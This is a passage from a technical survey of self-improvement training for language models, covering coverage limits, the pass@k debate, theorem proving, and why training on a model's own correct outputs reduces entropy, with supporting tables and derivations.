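The condition on λ means that selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the data. With K = 4 and λ = 0.2, they make up a sixth, and the KL divergence never exceeds 0.92.

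This stability limits how much the model can improve. In the 0/1 example, suppose half of each training set comes from the starting model and half from the filter. After one round, the correct solutions have probabilities 0.60, 0.12 and 0.03, and wrong solutions still have a total probability of 0.25. The next round produces the same mixture, so the success rate stays at 75%. Reference data from elsewhere can have the opposite effect, because training on a correct solution that the model never writes gives that solution a positive probability, and the filter then keeps it in later rounds.

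In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the reward was a classifier's confidence in its label. An image generator trained only on selected pictures produced increasingly unequal numbers of each class, although the reward did not explicitly favour any class. When selected pictures made up a third of the data, the classes stayed roughly balanced, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. The KL bound covers a share of one third only for K = 2, and this experiment kept one picture in twenty. Mixing selected pictures with other data therefore seems to stabilise the loop well outside the range covered by the proof.

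### Coverage as a ceiling

Selection can only reinforce outputs that sampling has found. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) gives a related lower bound on the number of samples needed for *sharpening*, in which a model trains towards the outputs it already scores most highly, without an outside checker. For any method that samples from the starting model and evaluates the samples, the number needed in the worst case grows polynomially with the *coverage coefficient*. This coefficient is roughly the average of 1/p over problems, where p is the probability that the starting model writes a best output.

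The hardest problems dominate this average. If p is 0.5 on half the problems and 0.001 on the rest, the coefficient is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501. However, *Self-Improvement in Language Models* cites repeated-sampling experiments that suggest the coefficient may be small for ordinary language tasks, despite the enormous number of possible outputs.

In practice, the ceiling also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a language model normally gives every possible output at least a tiny probability. A correct solution with probability 0.0001 has a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256 attempts and a 56% chance in 8,192. Training might make such a solution easy to find even though it was always possible in principle. The useful question is therefore which problems a model can solve within a stated number of attempts.

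### The dispute over new solutions

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether training on checkable answers lets a model solve problems that its starting version could not. Most of the evidence comes from policy gradient methods, so it applies only indirectly to filtered fine-tuning.

Yue and colleagues argued that training does not give models new solutions. They found that original models overtake trained ones on pass@k as k grows. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. On AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that its trained version solved.

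Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for school word problems that the models rarely got right. The original model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The trained model's lower entropy does not fully explain the result either. When its sampling temperature was raised to match the original's entropy, it did slightly better but still trailed the original at large k. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, all policy gradient methods, and found similar results with each.

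The best-known reply is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which Liu and colleagues published in 2025. They argued that the original model catches up mainly in subjects it had already learned well, and that longer training can add abilities in others. Their method, another policy gradient, limits the KL divergence from a reference model and periodically resets that reference so training can continue.

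Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested its models with up to 16,384 attempts per question, counting a question as solved if a model got it right at least once. The second version of the ProRL model gained 48 questions that its starting model had missed but lost 175 that the starting model had solved. Both solved another 2,388. When success is rare, chance alone moves some questions in each direction, but it would not normally make losses outnumber gains by more than three to one.

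Results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first ProRL model answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. In a task about counting legs, it scored 28% to the starting model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% to the starting model's 40% with 1,024. On three other puzzles, it kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. ProRL's claim therefore holds for some tasks, although across the whole test, training lost more questions than it added. Of the second version's 48 new questions, 39 were outside mathematics.

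The newest evidence complicates both views. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid that compares the two models' most likely next tokens at each step. If the tokens match, the hybrid samples from the original model. If they differ, it uses the trained model's top token. Only about 4% of the hybrid's tokens come from the trained model.

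| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained with a policy gradient | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead had disappeared by 256 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. Yet its choices at a few positions helped the original model solve more problems than the trained model solved alone. So reinforcement learning had taught it useful decisions, and the loss of variety elsewhere in its responses may have hidden part of their value. When the trained model wrote 92% of the responses in full and the original wrote the rest, they solved only 61.5% of problems within 256 attempts, so the benefit depends on combining the two models within a response.

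This does not prove that training created new solutions. The hybrid's lead of 5.9 points over the original at k = 256 has a 95% confidence interval that just includes zero, from −0.3 to 10.7. The hybrid also runs both models at every step, so it and the original do not use equal computation for the same number of attempts.

The best evidence on filtered fine-tuning itself comes from Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions to programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. On equally hard problems from two other benchmarks, the starting model's average pass@64 was 5.2%. After training on ordinary filtered samples, it was between 5.2% and 8.0%, depending on the number of samples and the temperature. Drawing 64 samples per problem instead of four made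 little difference. Filtering thus preserved coverage here but extended it little. Asking the same model to plan several distinct strategies before sampling raised the figure to 17.5%, without a stronger teacher. The model could therefore learn more from its own solutions than ordinary sampling had allowed.

### Raising the ceiling with outside solutions

Solutions from another source can extend coverage more directly. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from the larger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed the original model at every number of attempts they tested. In a closer comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same dataset in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while a policy gradient method reduced it on four. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the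 policy gradient method solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt and fine-tuning solved 36.0%, but with 256 attempts fine-tuning solved 66.9% and the policy gradient method 55.2%.

A small amount of help may be enough to take the loop beyond its starting point. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes a loop that uses a stronger teacher only near the limit of what the model can solve.

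1. The model makes 256 attempts at every training problem, and the algorithm records when it first succeeds.
2. The algorithm picks ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it just failed to solve.
3. The teacher writes solutions to these 20 problems, and the model trains on them.
4. Reinforcement learning continues on problems of suitable difficulty, and the next round measures the new limit.

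After three rounds, pass@256, averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the starting models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. The difference comes from problems where every sample fails. A standard policy gradient can't learn from these problems, because the baseline equals the reward of every sample and all the weights are zero. A few suitable demonstrations can make a first success likely enough for the loop to start learning from the model's own samples.

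### Transfer from easy problems to hard ones

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested whether practice on easier problems could supply that first success instead. They used 256 hard problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 128 long attempts at each one. They trained the model with GRPO, a common policy gradient method, on these problems alone or together with easier ones. The figures are success rates on the hard problems.

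| Training problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard only | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Hard, with partial solutions | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard, with partial solutions, and 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Adding easy problems made the model worse at the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, the tendency of policy gradients to improve a model most where it already succeeds. In a simple policy where one parameter controls the log-odds of success, the average gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This product is 0.21 when p is 0.3 and about 0.001 when p is 0.001, so the easier problem's gradient is about 200 times as large. In a test with one easy problem and one hard problem, the model learned the hard problem much more slowly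 when the easy one was unrelated than when it was closely related.

One remedy, POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), gives the model the beginning of a human solution. For each hard problem, the algorithm looks for the shortest opening from which the model can succeed at least once. Half of the training problems include such an opening. The model learns to continue from the opening but never trains to imitate it.

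The gains in the table are on problems the model attempted without help, so what it learned with help must carry over. Qu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model often revisits earlier steps while continuing from an opening, and so learns what to do in situations it might reach unaided. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or revisit anything in the opening. As they expected, it then did better with help and worse without it.

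Most of these results concern policy gradients, but one comparison used a form of filtered fine-tuning, in which the model trained on the human opening followed by its own successful continuation. This raised pass@16 on the hard problems from 7.4% to 24.5%, still less than GRPO achieved without any hints. It also slightly lowered pass@16 on HMMT 2025, a separate competition, from 53.0% to 50.9%. Training on complete human solutions did worse, reaching 12.4% on the hard problems. Both methods trained the model to copy text unlike its own.

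Ray interference may be weaker in filtered fine-tuning that averages within each problem, since that gives rarely solved problems more weight.

### Theorem proving

Formal mathematics is a good test of how far the loop can go. A model can't get credit for a lucky answer, and any formal statement can serve as a training problem, even if nobody has written a proof of it.

In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), Polu and colleagues applied expert iteration to Lean and found that alternating proof search with training solved far more problems than using the same computation for search alone. Given statements of varied difficulty, the loop progressed to harder ones without human proofs to copy. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a loop based on AlphaZero to solve three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. During the contest, it also generated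 variations of the contest problems and trained on them, which let the loop continue beyond its original training set.

*OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for individual rounds. It started with a 7-billion-parameter model that was good at competition problems and adapted it to optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best value of a function. The model proposes one proof step at a time, Lean checks it, and a search program decides which unfinished proof to extend next. Together, these three form the expert. When a search succeeds, every step of the finished proof becomes a training example.

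The training data included formal versions of two textbooks, nearly 7,000 problems translated from ordinary mathematical language, and theorems from Lean's main library, which the model proved again in its own style. The results below are for a new benchmark of 400 optimisation problems.

| | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.25% | 32.00% |
| After two rounds of expert iteration | 28.75% | 50.00% |
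| After further training on preferred and rejected steps | 37.75% | 55.25% |

Both measures rose, so the loop did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve in 32 attempts. The gain was largest for problems about the analysis of algorithms, where pass@32 rose from 16.7% to 41.0%. But the new problems and textbook proofs also brought in material that the starting model had not mastered, so the result doesn't isolate the loop's effect. The rise in pass@32 also doesn't settle the dispute over coverage, because a lead at 32 attempts can disappear with more attempts. In the AIME comparison, the trained model was still ahead at 64 attempts and lost its lead only at 256.

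The model improved more from proofs found by its own search than from the textbook proofs, much as Singh and colleagues had found with solutions to mathematics problems. When Li and colleagues trained the starting model directly on textbook proofs, it did worse on the benchmark. It learned to write valid steps in the textbooks' style, but many of those steps did not bring the proof closer to completion.

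Most of the improvement came in the first round of expert iteration. Li and colleagues suggest that the first round quickly improves performance on easy and moderately hard problems, leaving later rounds with long proofs in which one mistake is enough to fail. If the model chooses each step correctly with probability 0.95, it completes a 10-step proof 60% of the time and a 100-step proof 0.6% of the time. Search can recover from some wrong steps, but the model still finds long proofs least often, and those are the proofs it would learn the most from.

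## Why training on one's own successes lowers entropy

Expert iteration learns the most from successes that the model rarely produces, such as long proofs. If training on common successes makes rare ones rarer, the loop runs out of new successes to train on. Researchers use similar words for three different kinds of loss, only two of which are harmful.

### Accuracy gains, entropy collapse and model collapse

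Some entropy loss is part of becoming accurate. A model that spreads its probability over a hundred wrong answers has high entropy, and it has to lose most of that entropy to be right.

*Entropy collapse* also removes the variety needed for further improvement, including alternative correct solutions. The model may still be accurate on problems it has mastered, but on harder ones it keeps repeating the same failed approach.

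*Model collapse* results from training on unfiltered output, and it ruins the output itself. In *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) repeatedly had GPT-2, an early language model, write text and then train on it. After 100 updates it was repeating near-identical sentences about software releases, and by the end of the run, after 133 updates, it produced only repetition. The model predicted its own text almost perfectly while getting worse at predicting Wikipedia articles. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) proves that a model refitted each round to its own samples, with no fresh data, ends up giving all its probability to a single output.

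An exact checker prevents the worst of model collapse by keeping wrong answers out of the training data, but it does not prevent entropy collapse. It accepts every correct solution, including copies of ones already in the data.

### What filtering does by itself

Filtering doesn't always lower entropy. Suppose a model gives three correct answers a probability of 0.01 each and one wrong answer 0.97. Exact filtering raises the probability of each correct answer to 1/3, and entropy rises from 0.17 to 1.10 nats. If instead one correct answer has probability 0.7 and three wrong ones have 0.1 each, entropy falls from 0.94 to 0. Whether entropy rises or falls depends on how varied the correct answers are compared with the model's whole output.

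Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a ceiling on entropy for a given success rate C. If a problem has K correct outputs and W wrong ones within the model's reach, then

H ≤ −C·log C − (1 − C)·log(1 − C) + C·log K + (1 − C)·log W.

The first two terms measure the uncertainty about whether an output is correct. The other two measure the most variety possible within the correct and the wrong outputs, which occurs when probability is spread evenly within each group. Once C exceeds K/(K + W), the success rate of random guessing, the ceiling falls as C rises. It falls further when there are fewer correct outputs, as these figures for 1,000 possible outputs show.

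| Success rate | Ceiling with 10 correct outputs | Ceiling with 100 correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.13 | 6.75 |
| 0.9 | 3.09 | 5.15 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 4.61 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a model must find several distinct solutions to improve without losing variety. However, the ceiling is only an upper limit on entropy, and a trained language model often starts well below it. With 10 correct outputs, a model with a success rate of 0.3 and an entropy of 2 could reach perfect accuracy without losing any entropy. Any loss beyond what the ceiling requires must come from how the model was trained, and several features of ordinary training cause such a loss.

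### Finite samples

Exact filtering preserves the ratios between correct solutions, but a real round uses a limited number of samples. The earlier model, for example, solves a problem every time, using solutions A, B and C with probabilities 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. Suppose each round draws M accepted samples and the new model reproduces their frequencies exactly. With M = 4, the chance that C is missing from the first round is 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.85, and if it is missing, its probability drops to 0 and stays there in every later round.

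A convenient measure of diversity here is D = 1 − Σp², the chance that two independent samples are different solutions. At the start, D is 0.33. To find its expected value after one round, imagine drawing two outputs from the new model. Each is a copy of one of the M training samples. With probability 1/M, both copy the same sample and therefore match. Otherwise, they copy two separate draws from the old model, which differ with probability D. So the expected diversity after one round is

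(1 − 1/M)·D.

| Accepted samples per round | Expected diversity left after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 100 | 90% |

Under these assumptions, RAFT and STaR would lose all diversity on a problem in a single round, because they keep at most one output per problem.

Solutions disappear by chance, even though training doesn't favor the common one. Each solution keeps its share on average, so in the long run A is the only one left in 80% of runs, B in 16% and C in 4%. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) points out that geneticists have long studied the same process. In their Wright–Fisher model, gene variants disappear from a finite population by chance, even when none has an advantage. Larger samples slow the process. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) cites a result that total collapse takes on the order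 of n rounds with n samples per round, or about a million rounds in its text example. Rare items can disappear much sooner.

The calculation assumes that the model fits the samples exactly, that no old data remain in the training set, and that problems don't affect one another. Real training usually fits the samples only partly, so a solution missing from them keeps some of its probability. A technique that disappears from one problem may also survive because the model still uses it on others. The 6% therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict what would happen in a large language model.

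### Sampling temperature

Many training runs sample at a temperature below 1 to get cleaner outputs. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales, which makes likely outputs more likely when τ is below 1. If the next model fits these samples, it behaves at temperature 1 as the old model did at τ. Sampling the new model at τ sharpens the distribution further.

At a temperature of 0.7, one round raises the probabilities to the power 1.43 and five rounds raise them to the power 1.43⁵, or about 6. The example with three correct solutions then changes as follows, even with unlimited samples.

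| Rounds at temperature 0.7 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 55 million |

Singh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 when they trained with ReST-EM. If each round fit its samples exactly, this temperature would raise the original model's probabilities to roughly the third power over their three rounds on mathematics. Restarting each round from the original model doesn't prevent this, because the samples still come from the latest model. STaR's greedy decoding is the extreme case, a temperature of 0.

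Language models apply the temperature to each token, so the exponent describes the odds of individual tokens rather than of a complete proof. Herel and Mikolov sampled GPT-2's text at a low temperature of 0.8, which probably also sped up the model's collapse.

### Graded rewards

A 0/1 checker gives every correct solution the same reward. With a graded reward, Ferbach and colleagues' selection rule shifts probability towards the better of two good solutions in every round. If the two start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, the better one has 73% of the probability after 10 rounds and 99.3% after 50. With a smaller difference in reward, the same shift takes more rounds.

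Picking the highest-scoring sample lowers entropy much faster. If RAFT draws eight responses and two kinds are equally likely, it keeps the lower-scoring kind only when all eight are of that kind. The higher-scoring kind therefore makes up 99.6% of the training data after one round, whether its reward is higher by 0.1 or by 0.0001. When the checker is a learned reward model, a difference as small as 0.0001 may reflect only a bias toward a certain style.

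Even a 0/1 checker can act as a graded reward if the model treats different problems as the same. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of comparing two numbers. Reading the digits from left to right is enough to decide whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11, but not whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0, which requires arithmetic. In the paper's simplified model of reasoning, each step depends only on the previous one, and all questions of the same type start from the same state. The common shortcut works on more of these questions, so it earns a higher average reward than the rarer method.

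Bu and colleagues prove that REINFORCE, RAFT and two other common training methods eventually push the probability of every rare but valid line of reasoning below any chosen level. Questions that only a rare line of reasoning can solve then become practically unsolvable. The theorem assumes exact average gradients, so the effect does not depend on finite sampling. A real language model reads the whole question and can choose a line of reasoning to suit it, and Bu and colleagues do not claim that their result applies directly to large models.

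### Easy problems

The tilt towards easy problems, which Yao and colleagues corrected by varying the number of samples, can reinforce itself. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) found that it grew each round until the data contained almost no solutions to hard problems.

Finite sampling also reduces diversity fastest on hard problems, where the model has the most use for it. In the earlier example with 32 attempts per problem, refitting to the easy problem's 29 accepted samples removes about 3% of the diversity among its correct solutions. The hard problem, which the model solves 5% of the time, yields only one or two accepted samples. Refitting to two removes half of the diversity, and refitting to one removes all of it. There is also a 19% chance that no attempt succeeds, in which case the model's behaviour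 on that problem depends entirely on what it learns from other problems.

### Positive-only updates

Filtered fine-tuning raises the probability only of the outputs it keeps. Probabilities add up to 1, so other outputs must become less likely, including correct solutions that did not appear in the sample. Huang, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue from this in *Controllable Exploration in Hybrid-Policy RLVR for Multi-Modal Reasoning* that imitating an expert's responses lowers entropy overall. The argument fails when the imitated response is rare, because making it more likely can spread the probability more evenly.

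*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) derives how one update changes the model's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. A token's *advantage*, A, is how much better than average its reward is. If the model samples a token with probability π, that token's logit changes in proportion to (1 − π)·A, and the logit of every other token v changes in proportion to −π(v)·A. The next table shows the effect of one large update on a choice among three tokens, after the model has sampled the first.

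| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.90 |
| After an update with A = 1 | 0.741 | 0.184 | 0.075 | 0.73 |
| After an update with A = −1 | 0.438 | 0.441 | 0.120 | 0.98 |

The model samples its likely tokens most often and so keeps reinforcing them, but a rare token gets a larger boost when it does appear. If all tokens had the same advantage, the two effects would cancel out on average. Jin and colleagues conclude that positive advantages drive entropy collapse because of the first effect, which is an incomplete explanation.

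But a typical run can differ from the average. Suppose a correct solution has probability 0.001 and each batch contains eight samples. More than 99% of batches will miss it, and positive updates to other solutions will slightly lower its probability. A batch that contains it will raise its probability sharply, but a run of ordinary length may never have one. Taking several steps on the same batch makes this worse, since every step favours what the batch happened to contain. In Jin and colleagues' experiments with GRPO, final entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four.

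Negative updates raise entropy when they lower the probability of a common mistake, because that probability moves to other outputs. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for a simple model. If the model's most likely action is wrong, a step with negative updates raises entropy with a probability at least as high as that action's. Without negative updates, entropy usually stays the same until the model samples the correct action.

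They also tested this by removing the negative updates from GRPO, which makes it resemble an online form of STaR. In Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, the entropy of the next-token distribution then collapsed and the model tried fewer distinct equations. On mathematics problems, more of its responses ended in endless repetition. Setlur and colleagues argue that negative updates have their effect partly because penalising a wrong response also lowers the probability of stopping at that point, which makes the model more likely to continue and try something else.

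Jin and colleagues trained one model only on tokens with positive or zero advantage and another only on tokens with negative or zero advantage. Final entropy was 0.015 for the first and 0.88 for the second. Ordinary GRPO, which uses both kinds of token, ended at 0.018, so the negative updates did little to keep entropy high once the positive ones were included. The model trained without positive advantages had higher entropy than ordinary GRPO but lower average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, at 42.7% compared with 45.0%.

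*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) shows a risk of negative updates. If the sampled responses have similar gradients, and the gradients of the wrong ones are large enough, an update can lower the probability of every sampled response, including the correct ones. The lost probability moves to outputs that nobody has checked.

### When a policy gradient lowers entropy

Whether an update raises or lowers entropy depends on which outputs it favours. Making a likely output likelier concentrates the distribution, and making an unlikely one likelier spreads it out. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as a formula. For a small step of size η in state s,

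change in entropy ≈ −η·Cov(log π(a|s), A(s,a)).

The covariance, Cov, is positive when likely actions tend to have high advantages. This version applies to the natural policy gradient, which adjusts for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. For the ordinary gradient, π·A replaces A. Both versions assume that each action has its own logit.

In the two filtering examples, the sign of the covariance determines whether entropy rises or falls. When three correct answers each have probability 0.01 and a wrong one has 0.97, the covariance is −0.13, so a step of η = 0.1 raises entropy by about 0.013. When one correct answer has probability 0.7 and three wrong ones have 0.1 each, the covariance is 0.41, and the same step lowers entropy by about 0.041.

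In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive a more general formula for networks in which all actions share parameters. They conclude that entropy falls if the starting model is well calibrated, even when every update uses fresh samples. Such a model's confident answers are usually right, so its likely outputs have high advantages. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training a 7-billion-parameter model and found that it stayed positive throughout. It was higher for easier prompts, which also supply most of the accepted samples in filtered fine-tuning.

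The two kinds of gradient affect the variety of correct solutions differently. The earlier model writes correct solution A with probability 0.2, correct solution B with 0.1 and a wrong solution with 0.7. The natural gradient raises the logits of A and B equally, which preserves their 2:1 ratio, as exact filtering does. The ordinary gradient raises each logit in proportion to the solution's probability, so A's lead over B grows although both earn the same reward. If training follows the exact average gradient in tiny steps, the ratio reaches 5:1 when the success rate is 90% and 14:1 when it is 99%.

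Filtered fine-tuning with very short rounds follows the ordinary gradient, so it has the same bias. Longer rounds that fit each expert fully would restore the 2:1 ratio, but they would also fit the random noise in a finite sample more closely.

The covariance formula also applies to training without a checker. *No Free Lunch* (2025) considers a reward equal to the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of its own response. Responses with high probability then have high rewards, so each update lowers entropy. If the reward were instead the log-probability of the whole response, one round of Ferbach and colleagues' selection rule would turn each probability p into p·e^(log p) = p² before rescaling, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5.

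Like RAFT++, many policy gradient methods clip their updates, often once a probability has changed by 20% since sampling. Petrenko and colleagues prove that a clipping range of 20% limits the fall in entropy to 20% per batch. This is weak protection over a long run, since ten such falls would remove 89% of the entropy.

Petrenko and colleagues also found that rounding log-probabilities to a common 16-bit format makes increases in probability look larger on average and decreases look smaller. Clipping then stops the increases too early and the decreases too late, which makes it harder for rare correct tokens to become more probable. In one experiment, entropy rose instead of collapsing when numerical precision was improved. They therefore suspect that some reported collapses were artefacts of rounding.

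### The trade between entropy and reward

Cui and colleagues found a strikingly regular relationship between a model's accuracy R and its entropy H during reinforcement learning:

R = −a·e^H + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. The quantity e^H is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing between, so accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time this number falls by one. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, for example, accuracy is 33% at H = 1 and 44% at H = 0.5. It can't exceed 50%, which it reaches when entropy runs out at H = 0.

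The formula fitted training runs of 11 models from four families, on mathematics and programming. For one family, Cui and colleagues fitted it to the first 36 training steps and predicted final accuracy with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. On average, 73% of the models' entropy loss and 76% of their gains occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Three training algorithms produced the same curve for one model, which suggests that the constants depend more on the model and its data than on the algorithm.

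The formula is better understood as a description of what happens when nothing keeps entropy up than as a law that models must lose entropy to gain accuracy. Cui and colleagues fitted it to runs with no entropy control, and they note that studies using other models or outside data have found different patterns. Jin and colleagues provide a direct counterexample to such a law. When they adjusted training to keep entropy near its starting level, the model averaged 45.4% on the five mathematics benchmarks, slightly above the ordinary run's 45.0%, even though its final entropy was about 17 times as high.

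When a model loses entropy also matters. Petrenko and colleagues found that models with higher entropy over the whole of training tended to end up more accurate, while differences that appeared only in the last steps had little effect. A model that loses entropy early spends most of its training on attempts it has seen before, so it has fewer chances to find and learn rare solutions.

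## Experiments that measured the loss of diversity

Filtered fine-tuning learns only from correct answers. To measure how this affects a model's diversity, Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT and RAFT++, the variant that corrects for outdated samples, with methods that also learn from wrong answers, such as GRPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000 problems ranging from Chinese school exercises to olympiad questions. RAFT and GRPO both drew four responses per problem.

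GRPO compares each response with the others for the same problem, so wrong responses usually get negative weight. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an older policy gradient method that uses a second network to estimate how good a response is. The figures are average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses per problem.

| Method | Learns from wrong answers | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 3 billion |
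|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ finished only 0.2 and 0.8 points behind GRPO on the two models. It learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed sharply at about iteration 100 and then fell behind. Its entropy dropped much faster than GRPO's on both models, and the slowdown came once entropy had settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the model had too few different lines of reasoning left to try.

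The timing fits that explanation, but the two methods differ in other ways, including which problems they learn from. When all four responses to a problem are correct, GRPO gives them zero weight, while RAFT++ keeps training on them. This choice clearly matters. Plain REINFORCE, which penalises every wrong answer, reached only 24.2% on the Llama model, less than either version of RAFT. It reached 28.5%, about the same as GRPO, when Xiong and colleagues made it skip problems whose responses were all correct or all wrong.

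### The clipping test

Xiong and colleagues also changed the entropy of RAFT++ without adding wrong answers. RAFT++ normally stops learning from a token in a correct response once the token's probability has risen by 20% since sampling. This limit mostly affects rare tokens. A token with probability 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, while a token with probability 0.9 can't reach it without exceeding 1. Xiong and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower one at 20%. A token that rose by exactly the upper limit in every iteration would need 16 iterations to get from 0.01 to 0.5, instead of 22 under the old limit.

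With the looser limit, entropy stayed more stable and RAFT++ did better later in training. So a method that learns only from correct answers does not have to slow down as early as RAFT++ did with the tighter limit. But the test doesn't prove that higher entropy caused the improvement. The looser limit also lets the model learn rare correct tokens faster, which could raise accuracy directly and raise entropy as a side effect. Xiong and colleagues ran this test only on the Llama model.

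*AsyncWebRL* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that operate websites. Entropy fell from 0.057 to 0.010 with RAFT++, while it settled near 0.025 with GRPO. Clipping affected about 0.3% of the updates in both runs, so it doesn't explain the difference.

### Training on correct or wrong answers alone

In a more direct experiment, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight responses per problem. One run used only the correct responses, which amounts to filtered fine-tuning in very short rounds, and another used only the wrong ones. These are the results on the MATH test set.

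| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2% | 88.4% | 96.9% |
| Correct responses only | 74.1% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 88.4% | 95.5% |

Entropy fell fastest with correct responses only, stayed close to its starting level with wrong responses only, and fell more gradually with GRPO.

The pass@8 column matters most for expert iteration here because training drew eight responses per problem. If the next round used new problems like those in the test set, the model trained on correct responses would solve 84.1% of them at least once, compared with 88.4% for the starting model. That round would therefore have correct answers to fewer problems, even though the model's first attempts had become more accurate.

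The success of training on wrong answers alone may depend on the model. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that this method only matched a variant of GRPO at pass@32, and that training on only correct or only wrong answers harmed reasoning. But the paper confirmed the effect on entropy, which fell rapidly with correct answers alone and stayed higher with wrong answers alone.

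### Early comparisons with PPO

Results from 2024 were more favourable to expert iteration. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared it with PPO on Llama 2 models. Each round of expert iteration drew 96 samples per question at a temperature of 1, removed wrong answers and duplicates, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the rest. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K word problems.

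| Training | Accuracy with one attempt | pass@96 |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, two passes | 36% | 76% |
| Human solutions, four passes | 41% | 72% |
| Four passes, then PPO | 44% | 77% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 80% |

Expert iteration used samples from the four-pass model in its first round and stopped improving after two rounds. A better-guided version of PPO narrowed the gap to two points. When Havrilla and colleagues left out the human solutions, PPO scored slightly higher than expert iteration on GSM8K (32% to 31%), but expert iteration scored higher on SVAMP, another set of word problems (58% to 44%).

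The rise in pass@96 from 72% to 80% is weaker evidence against the idea that the loop reduces diversity than it first appears, because half of that rise only restored what extra training on a fixed set of human solutions had taken away. In 96 attempts at each training question, the two-pass model wrote an average of 3.7 distinct correct solutions, and the four-pass model wrote 2.9. Expert iteration trained on a more varied set of solutions and restarted from the pretrained model each time, which probably protected it from the same loss.

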